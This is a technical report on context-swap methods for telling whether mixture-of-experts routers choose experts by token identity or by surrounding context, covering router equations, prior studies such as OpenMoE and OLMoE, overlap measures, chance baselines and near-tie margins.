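# Context-swap methods for telling intrinsic from contextual expert specialisation in mixture-of-experts models

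## How a router chooses experts, and what intrinsic and contextual specialisation mean

In a mixture-of-experts language model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them to run for each piece of text. This design allows very large models that need relatively little computation to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them at a time.

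Researchers have argued for years about whether each expert specialises in a subject, such as medicine or Python. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that some analysts find experts that the router picks more often for certain domains, while others attribute the router's choices mainly to the identity of the word or to syntax. Much of the dispute is about whether the router picks an expert because of the word itself or because of the text around it. A context swap tests this by keeping the word, replacing the text around it and comparing the experts that the router picks.

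### The hidden state as a running sum

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An entry in the model's vocabulary is a token type, and one appearance of it in a text is a token occurrence. If every word is one token, "to be or not to be" has six occurrences of four types.

The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table that holds one embedding per token type. Every occurrence of "bank" starts with the same embedding, whether the text is about rivers or loans.

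A layer then changes the vector in two steps, starting with attention. In a decoder-only model, the usual kind for generating text, attention gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It then adds up information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The context that can affect a token's routing therefore consists of the earlier tokens and the token's own position.

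The experts come second. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, write in this form:

h_out = h_in + a + m

Here *a* is the output of attention and *m* the output of the experts. The vector that a layer holds for one position is the hidden state, and if one unrolls the equation it turns out to be a running sum: the embedding, plus everything attention has added so far, plus everything the experts have added so far. (Some recent designs are more elaborate. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel streams and mixes them between layers.)

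### The router equation and top-k selection

The router sits between the two steps. It takes the hidden state just after attention has added its part, and computes

s = W · norm(h)

where *norm* rescales the hidden state to a standard size and *W* is the router matrix, with one row for each expert. An expert's router score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled hidden state: multiply the two lists number by number, then add up. Training sets the rows, and nobody assigns topics to them.

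The model runs the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. This is top-k selection. Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 experts out of 8 in each layer, the open research model OLMoE 8 out of 64, Qwen3-30B-A3B 8 out of 128, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 6 out of 384. The winning scores pass through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

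m = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(norm(h)), summed over the chosen experts *i*

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a variant that applies the softmax to all experts' scores before selecting the top experts. This makes the selected experts' weights smaller but doesn't change which experts are selected, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

Suppose a toy model has three experts, hidden states of two numbers, and *k* = 2. The embedding of "apple" is (4, 4), and after a few lines of a recipe, attention adds (3, −3), which makes the hidden state (7, 1). Dividing by its root mean square, 5, gives (1.4, 0.2). If the router's rows are (1, 1) for expert 1, (1, 0) for expert 2 and (0, 1) for expert 3, the scores are 1.6, 1.4 and 0.2. Experts 1 and 2 have the two highest scores, so they run, and the softmax of those scores gives them weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. If expert 1 returns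 (2, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2), the layer adds (1.1, 0.9), and the hidden state moves on to the next layer as (8.1, 1.9).

Load balancing is any measure in training that spreads tokens over the experts, commonly a penalty on uneven use. Without it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shared experts bypass the router and process every token. Expert capacity is the maximum number of tokens an expert may process at once; the model drops any surplus.

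Limits on expert capacity can make routing seem to depend on context even when the router's scores do not. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenMoE* that a token late in a sequence can lose its expert because earlier tokens have filled it. A study of routing should therefore record which experts the router chose before any tokens were dropped.

### How the token and its context reach the router

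Token identity enters through the embedding, and context enters through attention. In the toy model, the embedding (4, 4) depends only on "apple", while attention's contribution (3, −3) depends on the recipe. Real attention separates the two less cleanly because it also gives weight to the token's own position, so part of what it adds comes from the token itself.

At the first layer, the router receives the sum of two terms, the token's embedding and one attention output. Attention at this layer combines only embeddings, so "context" is a blend of the neighbouring token types. At the last of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers, the router receives a sum of 96 terms: one embedding, 48 attention outputs and 47 outputs from earlier expert layers. The embedding is still in the sum unchanged, but the rescaling step divides the whole sum by its size, so the embedding's share shrinks as the sum grows.

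Counting terms gives only a rough indication of the embedding's influence, because some terms are much larger than others. Li and colleagues measured this influence by how much the embedding's contribution to the router scores varies across experts, since a contribution that raises every score equally cannot change the ranking. In OLMoE, they found that the influence was strong in the first two expert layers and declined rapidly after that.

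From the second layer on, the router's input also includes the outputs of earlier experts. Each expert applies a nonlinear function to the whole rescaled hidden state, which combines token and context information, so its output can't be separated into a part due to the token and a part due to the context. Li and colleagues found that past the first few layers of OLMoE, these expert outputs usually influence the router more than attention outputs do.

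Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, likewise expect early routing to depend mostly on the token and deeper routing to depend more on context. They also point out that, because the router is linear, two token occurrences with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores. Quite different hidden states can still be routed to the same experts.

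### Intrinsic and contextual specialisation

Specialisation is intrinsic if the router picks an expert for the same token types in every context, and contextual if the choice for a token type depends on the context. For a given layer, expert *e* and token type *t*, let R(t, c) be 1 if *e* is among the top *k* experts for *t* in context *c*, and 0 otherwise. Expert *e* is intrinsic with respect to *t* if R(t, c) is the same for every *c*, and contextual if it varies.

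Now suppose "apple" follows some program code and attention adds (−3, 3). The hidden state is (1, 7), which rescales to (0.2, 1.4), and the scores are 1.6, 0.2 and 1.4. Expert 1 runs again, but expert 3 replaces expert 2. A single routing decision can therefore be intrinsic in one choice and contextual in another, so it makes little sense to call a whole model intrinsic or contextual.

In real models, the distinction is a matter of degree. Averaged over many contexts, R might be 0.97 for one pair of expert and token type and 0.6 for another, and both figures depend on which contexts the researcher tested.

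Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) built both purely intrinsic and purely contextual routers in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*. They replaced the learned router with a fixed table that assigns each token type to an expert before training begins, which makes the routing intrinsic by construction. They also tried two purely contextual tables, one keyed to the previous token, ignoring the current one, and one keyed to position. On a set of Reddit discussions, a model without experts reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 24.90. One layer of 64 experts with the token table reduced that to 23.16, slightly better than the 23.65 of a learned router. The position table reached 25.07, worse than the model without experts. Intrinsic routing is therefore not necessarily a sign that training has failed.

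The first three expert layers of *DeepSeek-V4* also route each token by a fixed function of its number in the vocabulary. Changing the context around a token therefore cannot change which experts it is sent to in those layers, so running a context swap on them is a convenient way to test the experimenter's code.

Neither term implies that an expert has a coherent subject. A perfectly intrinsic expert could still process unrelated tokens such as "the", "harbour" and the semicolon. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features (interpretable patterns in the hidden state) that best predict the selection of each expert, and grouped them by meaning. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, each expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with 1 for a single subject and about 16.6 for random assignment.

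An expert's computation can depend on context even when the router's choice of expert does not, so evidence that the choice is independent of context doesn't extend to the computation. In the token table of Roller and colleagues, the token type alone decides which expert runs, but that expert still receives the full hidden state, including context. It can therefore process "bank" near a river differently from "bank" near a loan.

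### Why ordinary text cannot settle the matter

It is hard to tell which kind of specialisation prevails by running a model on a large body of text and counting which experts it uses, because some tokens appear more often in certain contexts. Xue and colleagues, who concluded that context does not affect their router's choices, noticed that one expert, number 21, received most of the code and mathematics, which made it look like a technical specialist. But the tokens it received most often included "=", "and" and the line break, all of which are more frequent in code and mathematics.

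A little probability shows how this happens. The share of a domain's tokens that goes to expert *e* is

P(e | domain) = Σ P(t | domain) · P(e | t, domain), summed over token types *t*

The first factor is how common a token type is in the domain, and the second is how often the router picks *e* for it there. Only the second can depend on context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router sends an expert every "=" and nothing else, and that "=" makes up 6% of the tokens in code and 0.1% of those in novels. The expert then handles sixty times as large a share of the tokens in code as in novels, even though context doesn't affect the routing.

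The opposite mistake is also possible. The token "def" opens a function definition in Python and is rare elsewhere. If the router always sends it to the same expert, the cause may be the token itself or the code that nearly always surrounds it. Text that would separate the two, such as a recipe containing "def", is rare. Using a larger corpus mostly gives more precise estimates of the same confounded frequencies. Comparing "=" in code with "=" in prose helps somewhat, but this works only for token types that occur often enough in both.

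### What a counterfactual comparison changes and holds fixed

A counterfactual comparison tests which experts the router would have picked for a token if the text before it had been different. With a language model, a researcher can run both versions, changing the earlier tokens while keeping the token type, model weights, layer and *k* the same. The token's position should also stay the same, so the replacement text should be as long as the original. Li and colleagues found that the first token of a text has a very different pattern of router scores from later tokens, so moving a word from first place to tenth can change its routing for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Any randomness also has to be turned off. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes routers that add random noise to the scores to encourage exploration, which could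 lead the router to pick different experts even in two runs on identical text.

Under these conditions, the embedding is exactly the same in both runs. If the router picks different experts, the difference must have come through attention, because nothing else differed at the start. The rescaling step may increase or decrease the embedding's share of the sum, but only because the other terms have changed.

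When the router picks the same experts in both contexts, the result is harder to interpret than when it picks different ones. The scores may have barely changed, they may have changed a lot without any expert crossing the cut-off, or the two contexts may have been alike in whatever respect the router responds to. In the toy model, expert 1 scored 1.6 both times although the hidden state went from (7, 1) to (1, 7). A change of experts is also ambiguous, because a new context usually brings a new topic, new grammar and new neighbouring words at once, and a single swap cannot show which of them the router responded to.

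## Counting the experts a token receives in ordinary text

The simplest method leaves the context alone. A researcher runs the model on ordinary text, gathers every occurrence of a token type, and tabulates the experts that the router picked. For expert *e* and token type *t*, the entry in the table is

share(e, t) = occurrences of *t* for which *e* runs / all occurrences of *t*

If "ed" occurs 1,000 times and expert 30 runs for 800 of them, expert 30's share is 0.8. In the notation of the previous section, this is the average of R(t, c) over the contexts in which "ed" occurs in the text. Each occurrence gets *k* experts, so the shares for a token type add up to *k*. With 2 experts out of 32, even routing would give every expert a share of 0.0625. In practice, some experts are used more than others, so it is better to compare an expert's share for a token type with its share for all tokens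 in the same text.

Like a context swap, such a table can show that context affects routing more easily than it can rule this out. A token may keep the same experts only because the text contained no contexts that would have changed the router's choice.

### Early observations

Zoph and colleagues (2022) used the method informally in *ST-MoE*. They passed a batch of text through a model and read the expert assignments layer by layer. The model's encoder, which reads the input, and its decoder, which writes the output, each had six expert layers of 32 experts. They found encoder experts that each mostly received one kind of token, such as punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names or numbers, but they selected these examples from among many experts with no clear theme. They found no comparable specialisation in the decoder.

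Sentinel tokens, which stand for blanks the model has to fill in, were spread less evenly over the experts in the encoder than in the decoder. The entropy of their distribution is 0 if one expert gets every sentinel and about 3.5 if all 32 get equal numbers. It was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder's layers, equivalent to an even spread over 3 to 9 experts, and 3.4 in every decoder layer, equivalent to about 30 experts.

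Zoph and colleagues suspect that the training task caused this. The decoder routed tokens in smaller groups than the encoder (456 tokens against 2,048), with a higher proportion of sentinels, so each group covered a narrower range of meanings. Load balancing would also contribute, because it discourages the router from sending a very common token to one expert.

A researcher can also sort the table by something other than the current token, such as the token before it, which gives a count by one token of context. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes some experts in BASE Layers, an earlier design, by the five tokens that most often came just before the ones they received.

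### OpenMoE and context-independent specialisation

The dispute over context began with *OpenMoE*, in which Xue and colleagues examined routing for progressively narrower categories of text. Text from different domains spread almost evenly over the experts, and so did code in four programming languages. Natural languages differed more. Simplified and traditional Chinese both favoured experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean favoured expert 14. Because different languages mostly use different token types, the team then examined single token types and found very strong preferences. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" each went to only a few experts, although they occur in all sorts of sentences.

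Xue and colleagues called this context-independent specialisation, which this report calls intrinsic specialisation. It led them to suggest removing the trainable router after the opening phase of training.

The two examples are weaker evidence than they look. The paper contrasts "an apple" with "another" to show how varied the contexts of "an" are. But OpenMoE is a decoder-only model, so the text after "an" could not have affected how the router handled it. The paper's examples for "ed" are "preferred" and "led". The earlier tokens do differ here, but "ed" ends a past-tense verb in both words. Neither "an" nor "ed" has much meaning of its own for the context to alter.

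To check that the pattern went beyond a few examples, Xue and colleagues computed a standard deviation for every token type with more than 128 occurrences, measuring how unevenly those occurrences fall across the experts. Most token types had a fairly large standard deviation, larger than those for positions in the text, and the team concluded that routing is context-independent for most token types.

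Halving the shares makes them add up to one for each token type. With 2 experts chosen out of 32, their standard deviation then ranges from 0 for perfectly even routing to 0.12 for a token type that always gets the same pair. A token type that occurs only once also gets 0.12, whatever the router does, so the check has to leave out rare ones. At 128 occurrences, chance alone produces only about 0.01, so the threshold is reasonable.

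Suppose the router sends a full stop to experts A and B at the end of a sentence, and to C and D inside a number such as 3.5. If 90% of full stops end sentences, the standard deviation is 0.11, close to the maximum, even though context decides both experts every time. The check measures how concentrated a token type's experts are, so a token type that appears mostly in one kind of context will look concentrated even if the router responds perfectly to the other contexts. To tell whether context affects the routing, a researcher has to record the context of each occurrence along with its experts, as measures of mutual information require.

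Another part of the same paper, which lists the top ten tokens for each expert, suggests that context has some effect. The router picks two experts per token, so a token type with a fixed assignment could appear on at most two lists. The token "ed" appears on three, and "the" appears on 11 of the 32. Some of these may be separate token types that look alike in print, such as "the" with and without a leading space, but that would hardly account for 11. Load balancing may prevent such a common word from staying with two experts. Still, at inference the router can separate one "the" from another only by what context and position have added to the hidden state.

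All of these plots come from the third expert layer, since Xue and colleagues saw no significant differences between layers. The 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE has experts in only 4 of its 24 layers, so the third expert layer is more than halfway through the model. Routing is usually expected to depend on the token in early layers and on the context in later ones, so this layer's position does not explain the result.

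### Vocabulary specialisation in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, turned the same count into a measure that they call vocabulary specialisation:

vocabulary specialisation(Eᵢ, x) = N⁽ᵏ⁾(x, Eᵢ) / N(x)

Here N(x) is the number of times token type *x* occurs, and N⁽ᵏ⁾(x, Eᵢ) is the number of those occurrences in which expert Eᵢ is among the *k* highest-scoring experts. They used *k* = 1, which counts only the top-scoring expert, although the model runs eight for each token. With 64 experts, each would be the top scorer for 1.6% of occurrences by chance.

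They applied this to a small sample of web pages, excluding token types with fewer than 10 occurrences. In layer 7, roughly the middle of the model, expert 43 scored highest for 100% of the occurrences of "Armenian", 95% of "Iraq" and 88% of "Singapore". Expert 3 scored highest for 92% of "grandmother" and 78% of "daughter". Expert 3 was also among the three most active experts in that layer on books, where family words are common, so part of an apparent preference for a domain may again come from the domain's vocabulary.

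Other preferences were much weaker. Expert 48 scored highest for 42% of the occurrences of "compared", 41% of "Then" and 33% of "instead". Although 41% is 26 times the rate expected by chance, other experts scored highest for the remaining 59% of the occurrences of "Then". Expert 48 may still have run for many of those, as one of the eight. With *k* = 1, the measure is sensitive to changes in which expert ranks first, even if the same eight experts run.

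The figures of 100% also need some caution. If an expert's true rate for a token type were 75%, ten occurrences would all agree about 6% of the time, which will happen often in a vocabulary of many thousands. The ten occurrences may also share nearly the same context. Those of "Armenian", for example, may well come from a single page about Armenia. A larger sample does not fix this by itself, but taking at most one occurrence from each document would help.

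Vocabulary specialisation was higher in later layers, which is surprising if context matters more with depth. Muennighoff and colleagues also sorted the table by the token the model was about to predict, and in later layers the experts specialised more in the predicted token than in the current one. Since the prediction depends on all the preceding text, this looks like routing by context, at least in part. However, the two kinds of specialisation are hard to distinguish. Expert 43 scored highest in every case where the model predicted "ijan", but "ijan" rarely follows anything except the first part of "Azerbaijan", so a preference for that predicted token is nearly the same as a preference for the current one.

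### How early routing settles in training

To find out when these preferences form, Xue and colleagues also compared the experts for "ed" and "an" at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The preferences overlapped almost completely, even though the proportion of code in the training data had fallen from about half to a fifth and the training task had changed from a mixture that included filling in missing passages to plain next-token prediction. Their explanation is that an expert becomes good at the tokens it receives. Sending a token to an expert that has never received it would increase the model's error, so training pushes the token back to its old expert.

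They infer that routing settles around the warm-up stage, the opening phase of training. They could not observe this, because they kept a checkpoint only every 200 billion tokens and the warm-up ended after roughly 20 billion.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured router saturation in OLMoE, which is the share of the final model's expert choices for a token occurrence that an earlier checkpoint had also made. After 1% of training, or about 50 billion tokens, saturation for the eight experts had reached about 60% in the most settled layers, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. After 40% of training, it had reached about 80%. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another openly trained model, where agreement rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and exceeded 70% in most layers by the midpoint.

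So there is good evidence that much of the routing settles early, but this doesn't show that the router ignores context. Saturation compares the same occurrence, in the same context, at two points in training, and a router that relied heavily on context could settle just as soon. The comparison of "ed" and "an" uses averages over many occurrences, and these could stay the same while individual occurrences moved from one expert to another.

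Experts can keep changing internally after routing has settled. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons, the individual units inside experts, in OpenMoE and OLMoE checkpoints by how much they contribute to the layer's output. Between neighbouring OpenMoE checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.92 for the ranking of whole experts but 0.84 for the ranking of neurons. They also found periods of training in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts while the neurons inside them kept reorganising.

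### Models built from a dense model

Xue and colleagues repeated their token counts on DeepSeek-MoE, which showed the same clear preferences as OpenMoE, and on Mixtral, which did not. They suggest that Mixtral differs because it was probably upcycled from Mistral-7B, which is dense, meaning it has no separate experts. In upcycling, developers copy the dense model's feed-forward network into every expert and then continue training. The evidence that Mixtral was upcycled is a post on social media.

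Muennighoff and colleagues also found weaker vocabulary specialisation in Mixtral than in OLMoE, and they too suspect upcycling is the cause. The number of experts does not explain the gap, because Mixtral has fewer experts and so a higher chance baseline than OLMoE. With 8 experts, each would be the top scorer for 12.5% of a token type's occurrences by chance.

*OpenMoE* explains Mixtral's lack of token preferences with two ideas that predict different things. The first is that experts which start as copies remain alike, so the router should show only weak preferences of any kind. The second is that a dense model's hidden states already carry meaning when the router begins to learn. The router could then respond to meaning from the start rather than to token identity, and its preferences should be strong and depend on context. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Mixtral used its experts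 almost evenly on every domain they tried, from code to books, which fits the first idea better. Mixtral's lack of token preferences is therefore poor evidence that its router follows context instead.

A controlled test would be to train the same architecture twice, once from scratch and once from a dense model, and compare how many experts each token receives. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models both ways and report that training from scratch eventually gave better performance, but that result doesn't show how the routing of a given token differed.

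### The insufficient-training explanation

Wang and colleagues swapped contexts in gpt-oss-20b and found that the same token was routed to different experts in deeper layers. They believe that OpenMoE's pattern arises from insufficient training, but they report no experiment on this.

The idea is plausible, because if a model has learned little about what its context means, its hidden state will contain little of that information for the router to use. The 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for OLMoE, and scored 26.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%.

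Other evidence counts against it. The preferences of "ed" and "an" barely moved between OpenMoE's checkpoints, whereas a router that was learning to use context should show some drift. DeepSeek-MoE trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as OpenMoE, and shows the same pattern. Neither point is decisive, because even in OLMoE's most settled layers, about a fifth of the routing choices still differed from the final ones after 40% of training, and those could include the choices that depend on context.

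The contrast with gpt-oss-20b cannot settle the question either, because the two models differ in data and architecture as well as in training length. The methods also differ. Xue and colleagues averaged over natural text, while Wang and colleagues chose very different contexts, and the same router could easily produce both results. Zhou and colleagues followed OpenMoE and OLMoE through training, but they tracked which neurons and experts mattered for each domain, without varying the context of a fixed token. None of these studies tests the explanation directly. A direct test could repeat the same context swap at successive checkpoints of a single model, such as OLMoE, whose checkpoints are public, to see whether a token's experts begin to differ between contexts during training.

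## Measuring whether two routing decisions agree

A context swap yields two sets of *k* experts, and the researcher needs to measure their similarity. Common measures can give very different values for the same pair of sets. In the earlier toy model, "apple" gets scores of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.2 after a recipe and 1.6, 0.2 and 1.4 after program code, so one of its two experts changes.

| Measure | Result for "apple" | What it ignores |
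|---|---|---|
| Shared-expert count | 1 out of 2 | Expert weights, and how close other experts came to running |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | The same |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.38 | Scores of experts that did not run |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity | 0.89 | Where the top-k cut-off falls |
| Distance between raw scores | 0.98 (0 if identical) | Where the top-k cut-off falls |

### Comparing the sets of experts

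The simplest measure is the number of experts that appear in both sets, *o*. Dividing it by *k* gives the routing overlap, which is 0.5 for "apple". Jaccard overlap instead divides *o* by the number of different experts in the two sets together:

J = o / (2k − o)

Neither set should include experts that bypass the router.

For a single pair, Jaccard overlap gives the same information as the number of shared experts, but it is easy to misread. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a Jaccard overlap of 14.3% for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and describes the experts as 86% different. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 14.3% means that they share a quarter of their experts, so the context changed 75% of the experts.

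The averages of the two measures can also differ. If one pair of decisions shares all eight experts and another shares none, the average is 0.5 on either measure. If each pair shares four experts, the average routing overlap is still 0.5, but the average Jaccard overlap is 0.33.

Both measures count an expert with 2% of the weight the same as one with 60%. Weighted Jaccard takes the weights into account:

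WJ = Σ min(uₑ, vₑ) / Σ max(uₑ, vₑ), summed over experts *e*

Here uₑ and vₑ are the weights that expert *e* gets in the two decisions, or 0 if it does not run. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used weighted Jaccard to compare the routing that led to the same output token in different texts. If one expert has a weight of 0.9 in both decisions and the remaining 0.1 goes to a different expert in each, weighted Jaccard is 0.82, while plain Jaccard is 0.33. If all the weights are equal, the two measures are equal.

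### Comparing probabilities and scores

A softmax over all *N* scores gives a probability for every expert, including those that do not run. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two such distributions, P and Q, through their average, M:

JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no expert in common. Subtracting the divergence from 1 gives a similarity. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) applies this kind of measure to word pairs.

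This similarity can reveal changes in the router's probabilities that leave the chosen experts the same. It can also miss a change of experts, as it does for "apple", and if a router spreads its probabilities almost evenly, any two decisions will look alike. One can also apply the divergence to the chosen experts alone, giving each a probability of 1/k. The divergence then equals the share of experts replaced, as *DuoMI* (2026) points out, so it adds no information beyond the count.

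Wang and colleagues compared the raw scores, before the softmax, by taking the root mean square of the differences between the two lists. The flaw in this measure is that adding 10 to every score in a list gives a distance of 10 from the original list without changing the chosen experts or their softmax weights. Subtracting each list's mean first fixes this. Score distances are also hard to compare between layers, because the scores may be more spread out in one layer than in another.

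The count or the routing overlap is the natural main result, since the question is which experts run. A measure of probabilities or scores is also useful when the experts stay the same, because it shows whether the context changed the scores at all.

### Correcting for chance

Two decisions can share experts by chance. In the toy model, any two choices of 2 experts out of 3 share at least one, so the overlap of 0.5 for "apple" is the lowest possible.

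To find the overlap expected by chance, suppose that the router picks *k* of *N* experts at random for each token, with every expert equally likely. Each expert in the second set has a probability of k/N of also being in the first. There are *k* experts in the second set, so the expected number of shared experts is k × k/N, or k²/N. The chance-corrected score is the overlap above this level, as a fraction of the most it could be:

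score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

A chance-corrected overlap score is 1 when two sets of selected experts are identical, 0 when they overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less than that. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) used it in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* to compare models with different numbers of experts.

In OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts, two random selections would share 8 × 8/64 = 1 expert on average. If two decisions share five, their chance-corrected score is (5 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 4/7, or 0.57, and their Jaccard overlap is 5/11, or 0.45. In Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8, the chance overlap is 2 × 2/8 = 0.5, so two decisions that share one expert score (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 1/3, or 0.33. Sharing half the experts scores higher in OLMoE, where four of eight gives 3/7, or 0.43.

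The correction accounts only for the average overlap expected by chance, and individual pairs vary around that average. If each decision picks 8 of 64 experts at random, two decisions share three or more experts about 5% of the time. OLMoE has 16 layers, so a single pair of tokens could well share three or more experts in at least one layer by chance.

### Experts that run for nearly every token

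The value k²/N holds only if all experts are used equally often. Suppose that 3 of 64 experts run for every token, and that the other five places are spread evenly over the remaining 61. Two unrelated tokens then share 3.4 experts on average, and the formula above would give them a score of 0.34.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that real models contain groups of dominant experts, which they call standing committees. Their procedure, CommitteeAudit, sorts MMLU questions into nine domains, such as mathematics and law. It records the router's probabilities at the last token of each question and averages them by domain. Experts that rank in the top *k* in more than 80% of domains become candidates, and the committee consists of the candidates that best combine high rank with steady rank.

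The study found committees of one to five experts in the layers of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, the highest share reported. In OLMoE, the committees' share ranged from 14.5% to 44%. The top-k sets had an average Jaccard overlap between domains of about 0.87 in all three models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, suppressing the committee in any one of the three highlighted layers cut correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, but the study did not suppress other experts for comparison.

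The 0.87 figure compares averages over whole domains, so it doesn't mean that two individual tokens share that many experts. Reading only the last token could also inflate the figure, because multiple-choice questions often end in the same words. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but mostly with different members. Of the 14 layers they list for both kinds of text, the two committees share exactly one expert in 8 and none in 6. Dominant experts therefore seem common, but which experts dominate depends on the text.

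Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) counted how often each expert ran while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote many answers to one programming prompt (*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*). The model runs 8 of 256 experts per token (k = 8, N = 256), so each would run for about 3% of tokens if use were even. In layer 14, one expert ran for 67% of tokens and another never ran. Two unrelated tokens would both use the first expert 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67). That expert alone adds 0.45 to the expected number of shared experts, more than the 0.25 that k²/N gives for all 256 together.

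Wang and colleagues found that the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but the two sets of experts diverged once the model began to generate an answer. They suggest that committees arise because the hidden states for all tokens have something in common, such as information about syntax, that raises the scores of the same experts every time.

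An expert that runs for every token is intrinsic by the definition used here, because changing the context never removes it. But changing the token doesn't remove it either, so finding it in both contexts of a swap is not evidence that the router responds to token identity.

The remedy is to replace k²/N with a baseline that reflects how often each expert actually runs. If expert *e* runs for a share fₑ of the tokens, two unrelated tokens both get it with probability fₑ². The expected overlap is then

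Σ fₑ², summed over all experts

This equals k²/N when all experts are used equally and is larger otherwise. In the example with three permanent experts, it is 3.4. A pair that shares five experts then scores 0.35 instead of 0.57. If the two contexts come from different kinds of text, the researcher should measure the shares separately in each and multiply them expert by expert.

Another way to estimate the baseline is to average the overlap between random pairs of different tokens from the same layer. For the shared-expert count, this should give the same baseline, but random pairs also show how much the overlap varies, and they work for every other measure in the table. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for image classes by comparing the Jaccard overlap between two classes with their typical overlap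 with all the others. The random pairs should come from text like that in the experiment, because committees differ between kinds of text.

### Near-ties at the top-k cut-off

A tiny change in scores can swap one expert for another if the experts ranked *k* and *k* + 1 have almost equal scores. The gap between those scores is called the margin. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware or with how many texts the model processes at once. When the margin is very small, these rounding differences are enough to change the routing.

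Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same texts through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two programs, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. A test that counts a token as context-dependent whenever its routing changes in any layer would therefore flag nearly every token, even with the context unchanged. Routing overlap is much less sensitive. If each changed decision replaced one of the eight selected experts, the average overlap would still be 0.99.

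Small margins are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports median margins of 0.047 to 0.078, with 62% to 79% of decisions below 0.1. At a margin of 0.05, the softmax gives the higher-scoring expert only about 5% more weight than the lower-scoring one. The routers in that study used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625, so some of these small margins may have been exact ties.

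Near-ties also become more frequent as the number of experts grows, because more scores fall within the same range. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, divided each margin by the spread of the token's scores and called the decision a near-tie if the result was below 0.01. In small models of equal size, near-ties rose from 2.7% of decisions with 8 experts to 23.3% with 64. When Xin compared training runs that differed only in rounding, the decisions that changed early in training were almost all near-ties, with margins typically several hundred times smaller than those of unchanged decisions.

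The first precaution is to run each text several times, varying the batch size or the hardware, and measure how often the selected experts change. A context swap has to produce more change than that to count as an effect. Fixing the software and batch size makes the results repeatable, and *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a way to get identical routing on different machines. Even when results are repeatable, a trivial change in the text could still replace an expert that was selected by a narrow margin.

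Researchers should therefore also report margins. In the toy model, expert 2 led expert 3 by 1.2 after the recipe and trailed by 1.2 after the code, a substantial reversal. A move from 0.02 ahead to 0.02 behind would produce the same shared-expert count. Repeating the analysis without decisions below some minimum margin helps, with the same rule applied to the baseline. If the model adds a load-balancing bias to the scores before picking experts, the margin has to include it.

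A small margin doesn't mean a routing change is harmless. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) tested this on models whose stored attention data had been compressed to 4 bits. Margins predicted fairly well which decisions would change, but were no better than chance at predicting whether a change would do damage.

### Four reference comparisons

An overlap of 0.5 after a context swap could mean that the token keeps many of its experts, or that any two tokens in that layer share half of theirs. Four comparisons, made in the same layer with the same measure, tell these apart:

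- **Same token, same context.** This is a repeated run. It should give an overlap close to 1, and any shortfall is numerical noise.
- **Same token, new context.** This is the context swap itself.
- **New token, same context.** This shows how much of the routing the context can preserve when the token changes.
- **Both new.** This is the baseline from random pairs.

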